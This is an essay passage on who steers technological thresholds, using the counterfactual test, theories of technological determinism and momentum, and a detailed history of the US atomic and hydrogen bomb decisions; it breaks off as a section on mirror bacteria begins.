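# Who steers technological thresholds once AI systems are powerful actors

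## What it means to steer a technological threshold

A technological threshold is a point at which a new capability makes large changes possible for the first time. Nuclear weapons allowed the crew of one aircraft to destroy a city. Biologists may one day build living cells that have no counterpart in nature. Another threshold would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same.

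A technological capability is distinct from the changes that people or machines make with it. A country whose physicists can split uranium atoms may build power stations, bombs, both or neither. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that having a technological capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or use it at all.

To steer a technological threshold is to affect whether, when and how somebody crosses it, and what they do afterwards, in such a way that the outcome would have been different if the one steering had wanted something else. A minister who chairs every meeting and signs every order is not steering if events would have gone the same way whatever the minister wanted.

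### People, machines or nobody

There are three possible answers to the question of who steers, and one is people. "People" can mean an electorate, a profession, or a handful of little-known officials or executives. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of whoever is in the room. He gave this as a reason for leaving the research centre he had directed to advise DeepMind's leaders from inside the company. If he is right, a threshold can be under human control even though almost no one has a say in it.

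AI systems may steer a technological threshold, but only if the outcome depends on what they aim at. Doing the work is not enough, since a crane does work too.

A threshold may also have nobody steering it, because the outcome comes from an emergent system, in which many actors or programs interact and produce a result that none of them chose. Dafoe's example is a pair of booksellers on Amazon, each with a program that set its price for a book by looking at the other's. Both programs did what their owners had told them to do, and the price rose to millions of dollars. If, for example, one program always asks 25 percent more than its rival and the other always matches its rival, each round multiplies the price by 1.25, and a 20-dollar book passes a million dollars in 49 rounds.

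### Six roles and one test

A large decision breaks down into six roles, often held by different parties. One example is a town deciding whether to dam its river.

| Role | What its holder does | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Puts a possible step forward | An engineer at the water company suggests a dam and a site |
| Setting the goal | Decides what the step is for | The council wants flood protection more than electricity |
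| Authorising | Says yes with binding effect | Voters approve the dam in a referendum |
| Carrying out | Does the work | A contractor pours the concrete |
| Checking | Finds out whether the work does what it should | A state inspector tests the wall and the gates |
| Stopping or reversing | Ends the work or undoes it | A judge can halt construction; a later council can tear down the wall |

Setting the dam's goal, designing the options and being able to stop the project can each matter as much as voting in the referendum. A reservoir for flood protection has to be kept partly empty so that it can take in a storm, while one for electricity should be kept as full as possible, so whoever sets the goal settles much of how the river will behave for decades. The engineer has power too, because the voters chose only between a dam and no dam, and perhaps nobody showed them what it would cost to move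 forty houses off the flood plain. The power to stop the project shrinks as the wall rises. Stopping in the first month means cancelling a few contracts, but it becomes far more expensive once the reservoir is full and people have built along its shore.

We can test whether the people in charge are steering by asking whether the outcome would have differed had they wanted something else. A list of who holds which role does not show this by itself.

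Suppose the council had not wanted a dam. If the valley would then have stayed as it was, the council steered the outcome. But suppose all the neighbouring towns have dams and offer cheap power to mills. A council that refuses to build loses the mills, then some of its taxpayers, then its seats, and ten years later its successors build the dam. The first council delayed the dam but changed little else. The cause was competitive pressure, the loss an actor suffers by holding back while rivals go ahead.

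Suppose nobody proposes a dam, but each farmer along the river builds a small weir to water a field. After the sixtieth weir, the river runs dry in August. No farmer wanted this, and no single farmer could have prevented it by wanting something else.

The farmers' case also shows that the test needs care. If all sixty had wanted a full river, they would have had one, and by that reasoning humans control almost everything that happens in human affairs. The test is therefore useful only when we change the wishes of particular people who have some claim to be in charge and leave everyone else's as they were. It can also give different results for the same event. The council that lost its seats had no influence over whether the dam was built, but it had real influence over when.

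### The idea that technology runs by itself

Long before AI became a concern, several writers argued that technology as a whole fails a test of this kind. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most uncompromising version of the argument. He wrote about what he called technique. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of his thought, explains that the term covers all methods and procedures for achieving maximum efficiency in any field, so a bureaucracy or an advertising campaign counts as much as a lathe.

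In a passage of *The Technological Society* that appears in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), Ellul argues that once people have measured the available methods and found the most efficient one, they can only adopt it. They are then recording a result rather than choosing, and he wrote that "a machine could effect the same operation." His example is surgery, where an operation that has become feasible "is not an object of choice". The process also sustains itself, because each technique creates problems that call for more technique. Cars, for example, brought congestion and pollution, which created demand for traffic engineering and cleaner engines.

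The surgical example is weaker than it looks, because surgeons all but gave up the lobotomy, which is as feasible as it ever was. Ellul could answer that drugs did the job better, but if efficiency means whatever won, his whole thesis explains every outcome after the fact and rules out none. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference where early listeners raised related complaints. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, found the notion of technique too broad, and the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong, who agreed with much of the argument, objected that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Ellul also had little interest in who paid for new technology. *Technique and Control* cites the electronic computer and the network that became the internet, both of which the American military funded for its own purposes.

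In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a general label for every claim that technology is somehow beyond human control. He admitted that the idea was on its surface "patently bizarre" and asked why so many sensible people had held it. He started from Kant's use of the word, in which a will is autonomous when it follows a law it gives itself and heteronomous when an outside law rules it. The outside law that ought to rule technology is human will, so to call technology autonomous is to deny that human will rules it. Ellul concluded that human autonomy cannot exist alongside technical autonomy.

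Winner proposed changing the question from who governs to what governs, as The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts. He asked whether some conditions or requirements prevail whatever the character of the people who supposedly hold power, which is close to the counterfactual test. Such conditions could come to prevail through a process he named reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, as Mars Hill Audio summarises it. For example, a town that built a dam to prevent floods may, once the dam has turbines, start looking for factories to use the power.

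Winner openly acknowledged the objections. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, had written that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons distracts from the officials who order them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had used such talk at Nuremberg, offering unleashed technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejected the excuse but was interested in how willingly Speer's audience had accepted it.

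### What historians found when they looked closely

Historians of technology have mostly rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Thomas Hughes (1991) set out the case against it in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. His best evidence is London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one consolidated system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 different types of supply system, running at 10 different frequencies, and its power was expensive. London's supply was fragmented because Parliament wanted local government to be able to regulate electricity companies or buy them out. From 1882 it passed laws that kept the companies within the boundaries of parishes and other old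 local authorities. British engineers were as good as any, and they understood the drawbacks of these laws and complained about them.

Hughes drew a second example from the economic historian Louis Hunter. Robert Fulton's steamboats, with their deep, narrow hulls and efficient low-pressure engines, did well on the Hudson but failed on the Mississippi. By 1818 local builders there had displaced them with broad, shallow boats whose high-pressure engines were wasteful but suited the sandbars, muddy water and cheap firewood. Hughes took this as proof that there is no one best way to build a steamboat. The example is weaker evidence against Ellul than Hughes supposed, because there was a best way for each river, and builders on the Mississippi had about as little choice as Ellul would have expected.

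The bicycle is harder for a determinist to explain. Social constructivists, whose school formed around a 1984 conference in the Netherlands, hold that society shapes technical systems, because many designs are usually possible and social groups fight over which will survive. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, whose study Hughes summarises, found that racing cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men in the late nineteenth century wanted different things, that makers offered each group different machines, and that nobody could tell which would last. The relative strength of those groups decided which designs survived.

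Hughes also developed the idea of technological momentum, which sits between the two camps. Large systems gain momentum as they grow. *Momentum*, a short account of the concept, says scholars use the term to mean that once the builders have made and carried out the basic decisions, the system tends to continue in the same direction indefinitely. Sunk costs are a large part of the reason. In the American suburbs that planners laid out for cars, for example, it is now hard to create a dense centre for people on foot. The result of the counterfactual test therefore depends on timing. The same wishes can have a large effect in the year of the first drawings and almost none thirty years later, as in the earlier example of the town with the half-built dam.

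### How competition can look like fate

Each side in this dispute had good evidence, and Dafoe wanted to know how both could be right. He developed an answer in his doctoral research and in a 2015 paper that opens with the question of who, if anyone, controls technological change. He told 80,000 Hours he had noticed that scholars' conclusions depended on their methods. Those who studied single inventions through letters and interviews found people making choices, while those who studied centuries found trends that hardly seemed to respond to anyone's choices. He compares the second group to an observer who reports that the sea rises with the position of the Moon. People who study wind and ripples would be wrong to laugh at this, but they could fairly ask how the Moon raises the sea.

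The mechanism he proposes is military and economic competition. At first, any group may ignore a new technology. Then one group uses it to gain an advantage in war or trade, and with it wealth, territory or bargaining power. Its neighbours must now either adopt the technology or keep their old ways and lose resources to the group that did. After enough rounds, only the ways of living built around the effective technology remain. People make the decisions at every step, under pressure from other people, but in hindsight the technology seems to have spread by a force of its own.

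Historians who look closely rarely see the pressure at work because groups anticipate losing a war and adopt the technology beforehand. An aircraft designer similarly tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. In the archives, the groups' motive appears as ambition, ideology or a wish to be modern.

Others had expressed the idea before Dafoe gave it a structure. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who observed that science and technology had strengthened the nations that adopted them, and that nations not inclined to adopt them then had to follow. More recently, Milner and Solstad argued in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of foreign technology because they fear attack or coercion.

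Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for some 250 years, and their government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how completely the country gave guns up. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government set out to learn every industrial art the West had. The shoguns had steered for two centuries by the counterfactual test, but after that their wishes no longer affected the outcome. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that they had that long because Japan is an island; a kingdom on the Asian steppe would have had much less time.

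London's electricity supply is a milder case. Dafoe, following Hughes, says that the local systems lasted until they became too expensive, and he links the move to a national grid to the Second World War. But Parliament had already legislated for the grid in 1926, so cost was probably a bigger factor than the war.

The mechanism should be weak if any of three conditions is missing. First, the technology has to give its user an advantage over rivals. The shape of a bicycle gave no country an advantage, which may be why social groups were free to settle it. Nor does a weapon give its owner an advantage if it would kill the owner's population as surely as the enemy's. Second, the rivals have to be near enough, or strong enough, to do harm. Third, they have to be unable to agree on restraint. If only a few groups can build the technology and each can see what the others are doing, none of them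 loses much by holding back together. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he thinks the pressure is still there.

The selection he describes works over decades or centuries, but a laboratory may cross a threshold in a few months. That is too little time for one society to lose out to another, and decision makers act on their estimates of what a rival will do, which can be wrong. A warning that an adversary is about to pull ahead can lead a government to act whether or not it is true. When a government does act on such a warning, the people who gave it and those who chose to believe it have more influence than the theory would suggest.

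Competition would end if there were no rivals left. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a single dominant AI system. Such a power could decline a technology for as long as it liked, and others might or might not have a say in the decision.

### What stays open if every capability arrives in the end

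Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This gives a reason, independent of any theory of competition, to suspect that steering is futile in the long run. The conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if some feasible technology never got built even though research in general went on. One can also accept the conjecture and think that research will at some point stop.

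The conjecture is about which capabilities arrive, not when, so it is consistent with a capability arriving in 2045 or in 2450. If it is true, a ban on one line of research only delays the capability, unless all research ends. But a delay of four centuries would achieve most of what the ban's supporters could have hoped for.

People can shift the timing of some technologies more than others. Dafoe's example is the method for training neural networks, the software behind modern AI. The mathematical insight came decades before it was useful, because computing was too expensive. If nobody had found it by the time computing was cheap, any doctoral student could have stumbled on it. So neither genius nor reluctance could have moved the breakthrough far outside the window set by the price of computing. He makes a similar guess about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers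 train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers worried about safety developed it, but he suggests that without them the market might have produced it perhaps two years later.

The order in which technologies arrive is not fixed either, and Bostrom says the results may depend on it, as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car and had ready. The hope of developing protective inventions before dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Dafoe thinks it is important and difficult. Somebody has to identify two workable paths at a moment when a little extra effort would decide between them, and then foresee where each one leads. Few people have shown much skill at the second task, and the first is valuable enough that investors would pay well for it.

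### Why an AI agent is a different kind of machine

The older debate was partly about whether technology has any agency of its own. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that some earlier scholars, including Ellul, wrote as if it did, and that a later generation criticised them for it. These critics argued that anyone who looked closely at an invention would find people with interests and ideas, not a Machine. Wiblin made a similar point in the interview, saying that technology has no agency, at least so far, and that humans seem to perform all the actions that produce the outcome.

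An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal stated in ordinary words. It chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, and uses the result to choose the next one. It continues until it judges the task finished or somebody stops it.

Earlier machines fully held only one of the six roles. Winner cites Aristotle's remark that masters would need no slaves if each tool could do its own work, at a command or "by intelligent anticipation", as if a shuttle wove by itself. In 1977 Winner thought computer programs had met this condition, but they had met only the part about commands. An automatic loom wove the pattern that somebody had punched into its cards, but it could not suggest a better pattern or notice that the cloth was ugly. Some machines checked things in a narrow way. A thermostat compares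 a room's temperature with a number that a person chose, but it cannot detect that the room is empty and the heating is wasted.

An agent can take on the rest. If told to reduce flood damage in the town, it might study the river records and propose a dam that nobody had thought of. It might decide that protecting the school matters more than protecting the car park, and so set a goal within the one it was given. After the next storm, it could read the gauges and judge whether the gates had worked. If the council gave it a budget and the right to sign contracts, it could authorise the repairs. Delegation means handing over a role in this way while keeping at least the formal right to take it back. A wary town can insist on human approval, which means the agent's proposal takes effect only after a person accepts it. Dafoe thinks the need for such review grows with the stakes of the decision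 and the means of action the agent controls, and is greatest when it controls weapons.

An AI agent is a particular program with an owner and a record of what it did, unlike Ellul's "technique," an abstraction that covered much of modern life. Still, someone who traces how a decision was made may now find that an AI agent, rather than a person, wrote one of the proposals. Melman's remark that men can be captives only of other men was true of the machines he knew, but with AI agents it has to be checked case by case.

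The counterfactual test still works when the roles are split between people and AI systems, and its result doesn't depend only on how many roles each holds. Suppose an agent holds five of the six roles, the council keeps only the power to stop it, and the river ends up as the council wanted. If a council with different wishes would have got a different river, the council steered and the agent carried out its wishes. Now suppose the council keeps the authorising role but signs every plan the agent proposes, because no councillor can follow the hydrology and the last three plans turned out well. Councillors who wanted something else would have signed the same plans, so their formal approval doesn't show that the council steered. To find out who or what did, one would have to ask what would have happened if the agent had been aiming for a different river.

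## The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, 1939–1950

Between 1939 and 1950 the United States built the atomic bomb, used it twice and decided to build the hydrogen bomb. People held all six roles throughout, so the period is a baseline for the later cases, in which AI systems or trading programs hold some of the roles.

### From a letter to a factory

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium atoms, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a chain of such splittings might power a bomb. One of them was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had moved to the United States and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter of warning to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered on 11 October. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Roosevelt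 set up a committee on uranium and provided $6,000, a small immediate result for a letter that people often credit with launching the American bomb project.

A British committee code-named MAUD had a larger effect. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had started out sceptical but now thought a bomb was practicable. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee thought any capable physicist, in Germany or elsewhere, would probably think of its method. It also argued that the work was worth doing even if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

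Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the British findings with helping to improve the American effort's prospects. James Conant, a chemist who helped run wartime research, had wanted to postpone uranium work until after the war. He changed his mind in September 1941, saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). The full-scale effort began that December, one day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 1942 the Army took it over as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

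If Roosevelt and his advisers had refused to build an atomic bomb, somebody would very probably have built one eventually, because the physics was public. But their choice greatly affected when it was built. The first test came less than a month before Japan surrendered, so a year's delay in 1941 might well have left the United States without a bomb to use in the war.

### The German bomb that did not exist

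The competitive pressure in 1941 came from a mistaken estimate of Germany's progress. Germany had given up a serious attempt at a bomb well before the Americans found out. In November 1944 an American intelligence team searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and learned how little the Germans had achieved.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account* he recalls that he asked to leave when he heard that the Germans had abandoned their project, and that he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes him as the only scientist who left for moral reasons.

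Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and they put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He considered all these colleagues part of a minority with a social conscience, and judged that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

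The scientists had also been mistaken about who set the project's goal. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later, but a paper Groves prepared in April 1945 also leaves Germany out. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a guide to the declassified documents, quotes its statement that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan."

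Rotblat's wishes made no difference by the counterfactual test, since the work went on at the same pace without him. If all the scientists who shared his reason for joining had left together, they could probably have delayed the bomb past the end of the war. But security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the others each considered largely on their own whether to leave.

### The advice that reached Truman and the advice that did not

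Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and his successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing about the project. Groves and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed him on 25 April. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Groves's paper alone ran to 23 pages. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he disliked reading papers.

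A committee of officers and scientists was already choosing targets. It met in April and May and looked for large urban areas more than three miles across. Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy and whose members included Conant and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. On 31 May its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and they recommended an attack without warning. They discussed how to use the bomb but spent little time on whether to use it.

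Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did ask whether. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues proposed that the United States first show the weapon to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Their argument had two branches:

- If international control of nuclear weapons was possible, a surprise attack on Japan could ruin it, because no country would trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then suddenly used it.
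- If control was impossible, an arms race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration, so it was better to keep the bomb hidden while America built up its lead.

The Franck Report argued that if international control of nuclear weapons was not possible, the United States should delay the start of an arms race for as long as it could. That argument counts against a demonstration in the desert as much as against Hiroshima, and the scientists proposed the demonstration only on the hopeful assumption that control was possible. Their forecast that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start was a good one, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

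James Franck took the document to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, attached a note objecting that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. He added that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. On 16 June, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee agreed on 21 June. One of its members, Ralph Bard of the Navy, then changed his mind and asked for Japan to be warned first, but his request had no effect.

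Szilard tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which he and 69 others signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. Truman had already left for the Allied conference at Potsdam and never saw the petition. He might have thought he had met the first condition. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded surrender, and Japan's prime minister said he would ignore it. But the declaration did not say whether the emperor could stay, which mattered most to Japan's leaders.

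### Two orders

The order to use the bomb went out on 25 July 1945. The commanders of the Army Air Forces had asked for it in writing, apparently because they did not want to take responsibility for the attack themselves. Groves drafted the order. Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved it, and Marshall's deputy, Handy, signed it. *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) directed the Air Forces to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. More bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff".

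Truman very likely discussed this order, but he did not sign it. It reserved only the release of information about the weapon to him and Stimson. Most importantly, the order meant that from 25 July onward, American crews would go on destroying cities without any further decision unless somebody acted to stop them.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killing at least 70,000 people at once. Officers on the Pacific island of Tinian settled the timing of the second attack without consulting the president. The crew could not bomb Kokura, their intended target, and flew on to Nagasaki, where they killed at least 39,000 people. The historians Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin have argued that Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki by keeping tight control instead of leaving delivery to Groves. The historian Robert Maddox replies that a second bomb was necessary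 because hardliners in Tokyo could have explained away the first.

On 10 August Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop after about 17 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids."

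Truman gave up little by ordering the halt, since Japan had offered that same day to surrender on one condition, and he still had the weapon. *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (National Security Archive, 2017) records that he was weighing a third atomic attack on 14 August, only hours before the final surrender reached him. But he had changed the default, so that no one could drop another bomb without his order.

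| Role | 1939–1944 | May to 9 August 1945 | From 10 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Szilard, the MAUD scientists, Conant | Groves, the target planners, the Interim Committee | Groves and Army planners |
| Setting the goal | Roosevelt and a few advisers; many scientists assumed it was to deter Germany | Stimson and the Interim Committee | Truman |
| Authorising | Roosevelt | Stimson and Marshall in writing, Truman by raising no objection | Truman |
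| Carrying out | The Army, its scientists and industrial firms | Groves's staff and the bomber crews | The same people, waiting for an order |
| Checking | Scientific committees | Project scientists, who tested the weapon; nobody independent checked the choice of targets | Truman, with the first damage reports from Hiroshima |
| Stopping | Roosevelt | Truman and Stimson, who used the power only to spare Kyoto | Truman |

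### Whether anyone decided

Truman always said that the decision to use the atomic bomb had been his, and Louis Morton wrote in his account for the U.S. Army that "there was never any doubt of that". Groves, however, described Truman as carried along by events already in motion. Troy Media's *Maj. Gen. Leslie Groves had a reputation for getting things done* quotes his remark that Truman was "like a little boy on a toboggan".

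Historians disagree about whether Truman made a real decision to use the bomb, and they don't divide according to whether they think the bombing was right. Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz, who argued that American leaders wanted the bomb partly for leverage over Moscow, think he did, by choosing among forms of diplomacy and war. American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision* defends the bombing and also treats it as his choice, one he owed to the men under his command. Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the weapon. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls it a decision not to override existing plans. This is close to what Hughes meant by momentum, though the project had gathered it in three years rather than thirty.

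The documents favour Bernstein, since none shows Truman weighing the bomb against an alternative and choosing. Not Even Past, a history site, explains that Truman was approving a press release when he wrote "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2" in late July, a note that historians have cited as his decision to use the bomb. Groves's own testimony is less trustworthy, because portraying the president as having little control makes Groves's role look more important.

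Wellerstein asks whether Truman understood what was about to happen. Stimson had spent weeks trying to remove Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the top of the target list, and on 24 July Truman agreed. The next day Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one", and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Wellerstein takes this literally, whereas most scholars have read it as self-deception or ignorance of the bomb's power. He thinks Stimson contrasted Kyoto and Hiroshima so sharply that Truman came to believe Hiroshima was a military base. Truman may not have expected the bombing of Nagasaki either. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave dates for bombs of the type already tested, the first about 6 August and the next about 24 August, but did not mention that a second, untested type would be ready at almost the same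 time as the first.

If this is right, Truman wanted to spare civilians from the bomb but did not get what he wanted. Some evidence points the other way. On 6 June, Stimson had briefed Truman on the Interim Committee's conclusions, including the one about workers' houses, and had shared his own doubts about bombing cities. Truman had therefore heard that civilians were at risk, even if he did not take it in. The Publishers Weekly review of Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* calls his account sensational, but it also reports one of his better pieces of evidence, a sample announcement prepared for Truman that gave the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

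Truman could have stopped the bombing. When he ordered a halt on 10 August, Marshall carried it out the same day, and there is no reason to think Marshall would have disobeyed in July. The toboggan is therefore a misleading image. But Truman wanted the war over quickly and believed his generals were aiming at a military base, so he had no reason to stop them. Stimson steered the choice of city more than Truman did. If Stimson had wanted to bomb Kyoto, as Groves did, it would have been the first target.

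Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, recounts that after Nagasaki, Truman resisted the military's demands for custody of the bombs. He gave up a small number during the Korean War but kept the sole authority to order the use of any of them. Wellerstein believes this helped to prevent another nuclear attack. If so, Truman had far more influence over the bomb in these years than he had before Nagasaki.

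### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 came sooner than most American officials had expected. Several people, among them the physicist Edward Teller, now pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. Deuterium is cheap, and once designers could make it fuse, they could put as much in a bomb as an aircraft or ship could carry.

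The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Conant and Fermi were members. The eight members who attended the meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949 unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They still supported other nuclear weapons, and in the same document they called for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and asked whether the country was producing enough fissionable material. They opposed the all-out effort even though they thought a concentrated one had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

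They objected that a weapon able to devastate hundreds of square miles could only be used to kill vast numbers of civilians. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. The six answered the argument that the Russians might succeed by saying that an American programme would not deter them, and that America could retaliate about as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs if the Russians ever used a Super. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to a pledge that other nations would join. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country could hardly finish the weapon without testing it, and others would probably detect the test.

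Supporters of the programme argued that the Soviet Union would build a Super whatever America did, and that forgoing it would therefore mean choosing second place or even surrender. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and others. The Commission usually settled questions about new weapons itself, but it told Truman in a report, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not finally resolve this one.

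Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who had been the Interim Committee's secretary, later said the deciding meeting took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, his advisers said they could, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice. He did not want the weapon. *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (Horgan, 2026) quotes him telling a colleague that it was not easy to order a weapon "that will kill ten million people."

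### If Truman had refused

The Soviet programme began before Truman's order. In 1948 its leaders set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm to study a hydrogen bomb, and that year his student Andrei Sakharov thought of a workable design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviets tested it in August 1953. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, or 400,000 tons of TNT, some 25 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but there was a limit to how powerful the design could be made. The Americans had already tested a design without that limit in November 1952, at about 10 megatons. The Soviets tested one in November 1955.

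Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that American restraint would not have moved Stalin, who would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov had worked on the Soviet programme, but he could not be sure what Stalin would have thought. If he was right, Truman could have affected which country built the hydrogen bomb first and by how long, but an American refusal alone could not have prevented its development.

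A refusal might still have been safe. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs, and in 1952 it tested one of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of the following year. York argued that it could therefore have waited for evidence of a Soviet Super and then built its own without ever being at Moscow's mercy. This is a strong answer to those who equated restraint with surrender, though on his account both countries would probably still have built hydrogen bombs, a few years later than they did.

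The proposal by Fermi and Rabi had a better chance of changing the outcome, because it met one of the conditions under which Dafoe's mechanism should fail. Only two countries could build the weapon soon, and each could detect the other's tests. Stalin would probably have refused the pledge or cheated on it. But he died in March 1953, before either Soviet test, and his successors might have seen some value in an agreement not to test first. The United States never made the offer, so nobody can know whether it would have worked.

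Once Truman had given the order, the dissenters helped to carry it out. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman, but the head of the Commission refused, and Oppenheimer went on advising a programme he had opposed. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would clearly work, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains that he did so largely because he thought the Soviets were bound to build a hydrogen bomb.

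People held every role in the hydrogen bomb decision, and Truman had the legal power to say no. But the United States would probably have had the weapon by the mid-1950s whether or not its president wanted it, so the wishes of officials in Washington did not settle whether hydrogen bombs would exist. Conant advised the government on both bombs. In 1941 he said that America must build the atomic bomb before Germany did, and the government acted within months. The government went ahead with the hydrogen bomb despite his advice in 1949 not to build it even if the Soviet Union might.

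## The call to stop work on mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. The case tests whether people can decline to cross a technological threshold. It is an easier test than the hydrogen bomb, which two governments were already working towards when Conant and his colleagues advised against it, because nobody is yet able to create mirror bacteria.

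### Molecules of the opposite hand

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids in its proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would have the opposite form of all these molecules, including left-handed DNA and right-handed amino acids. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, so somebody would have to make one in a laboratory.

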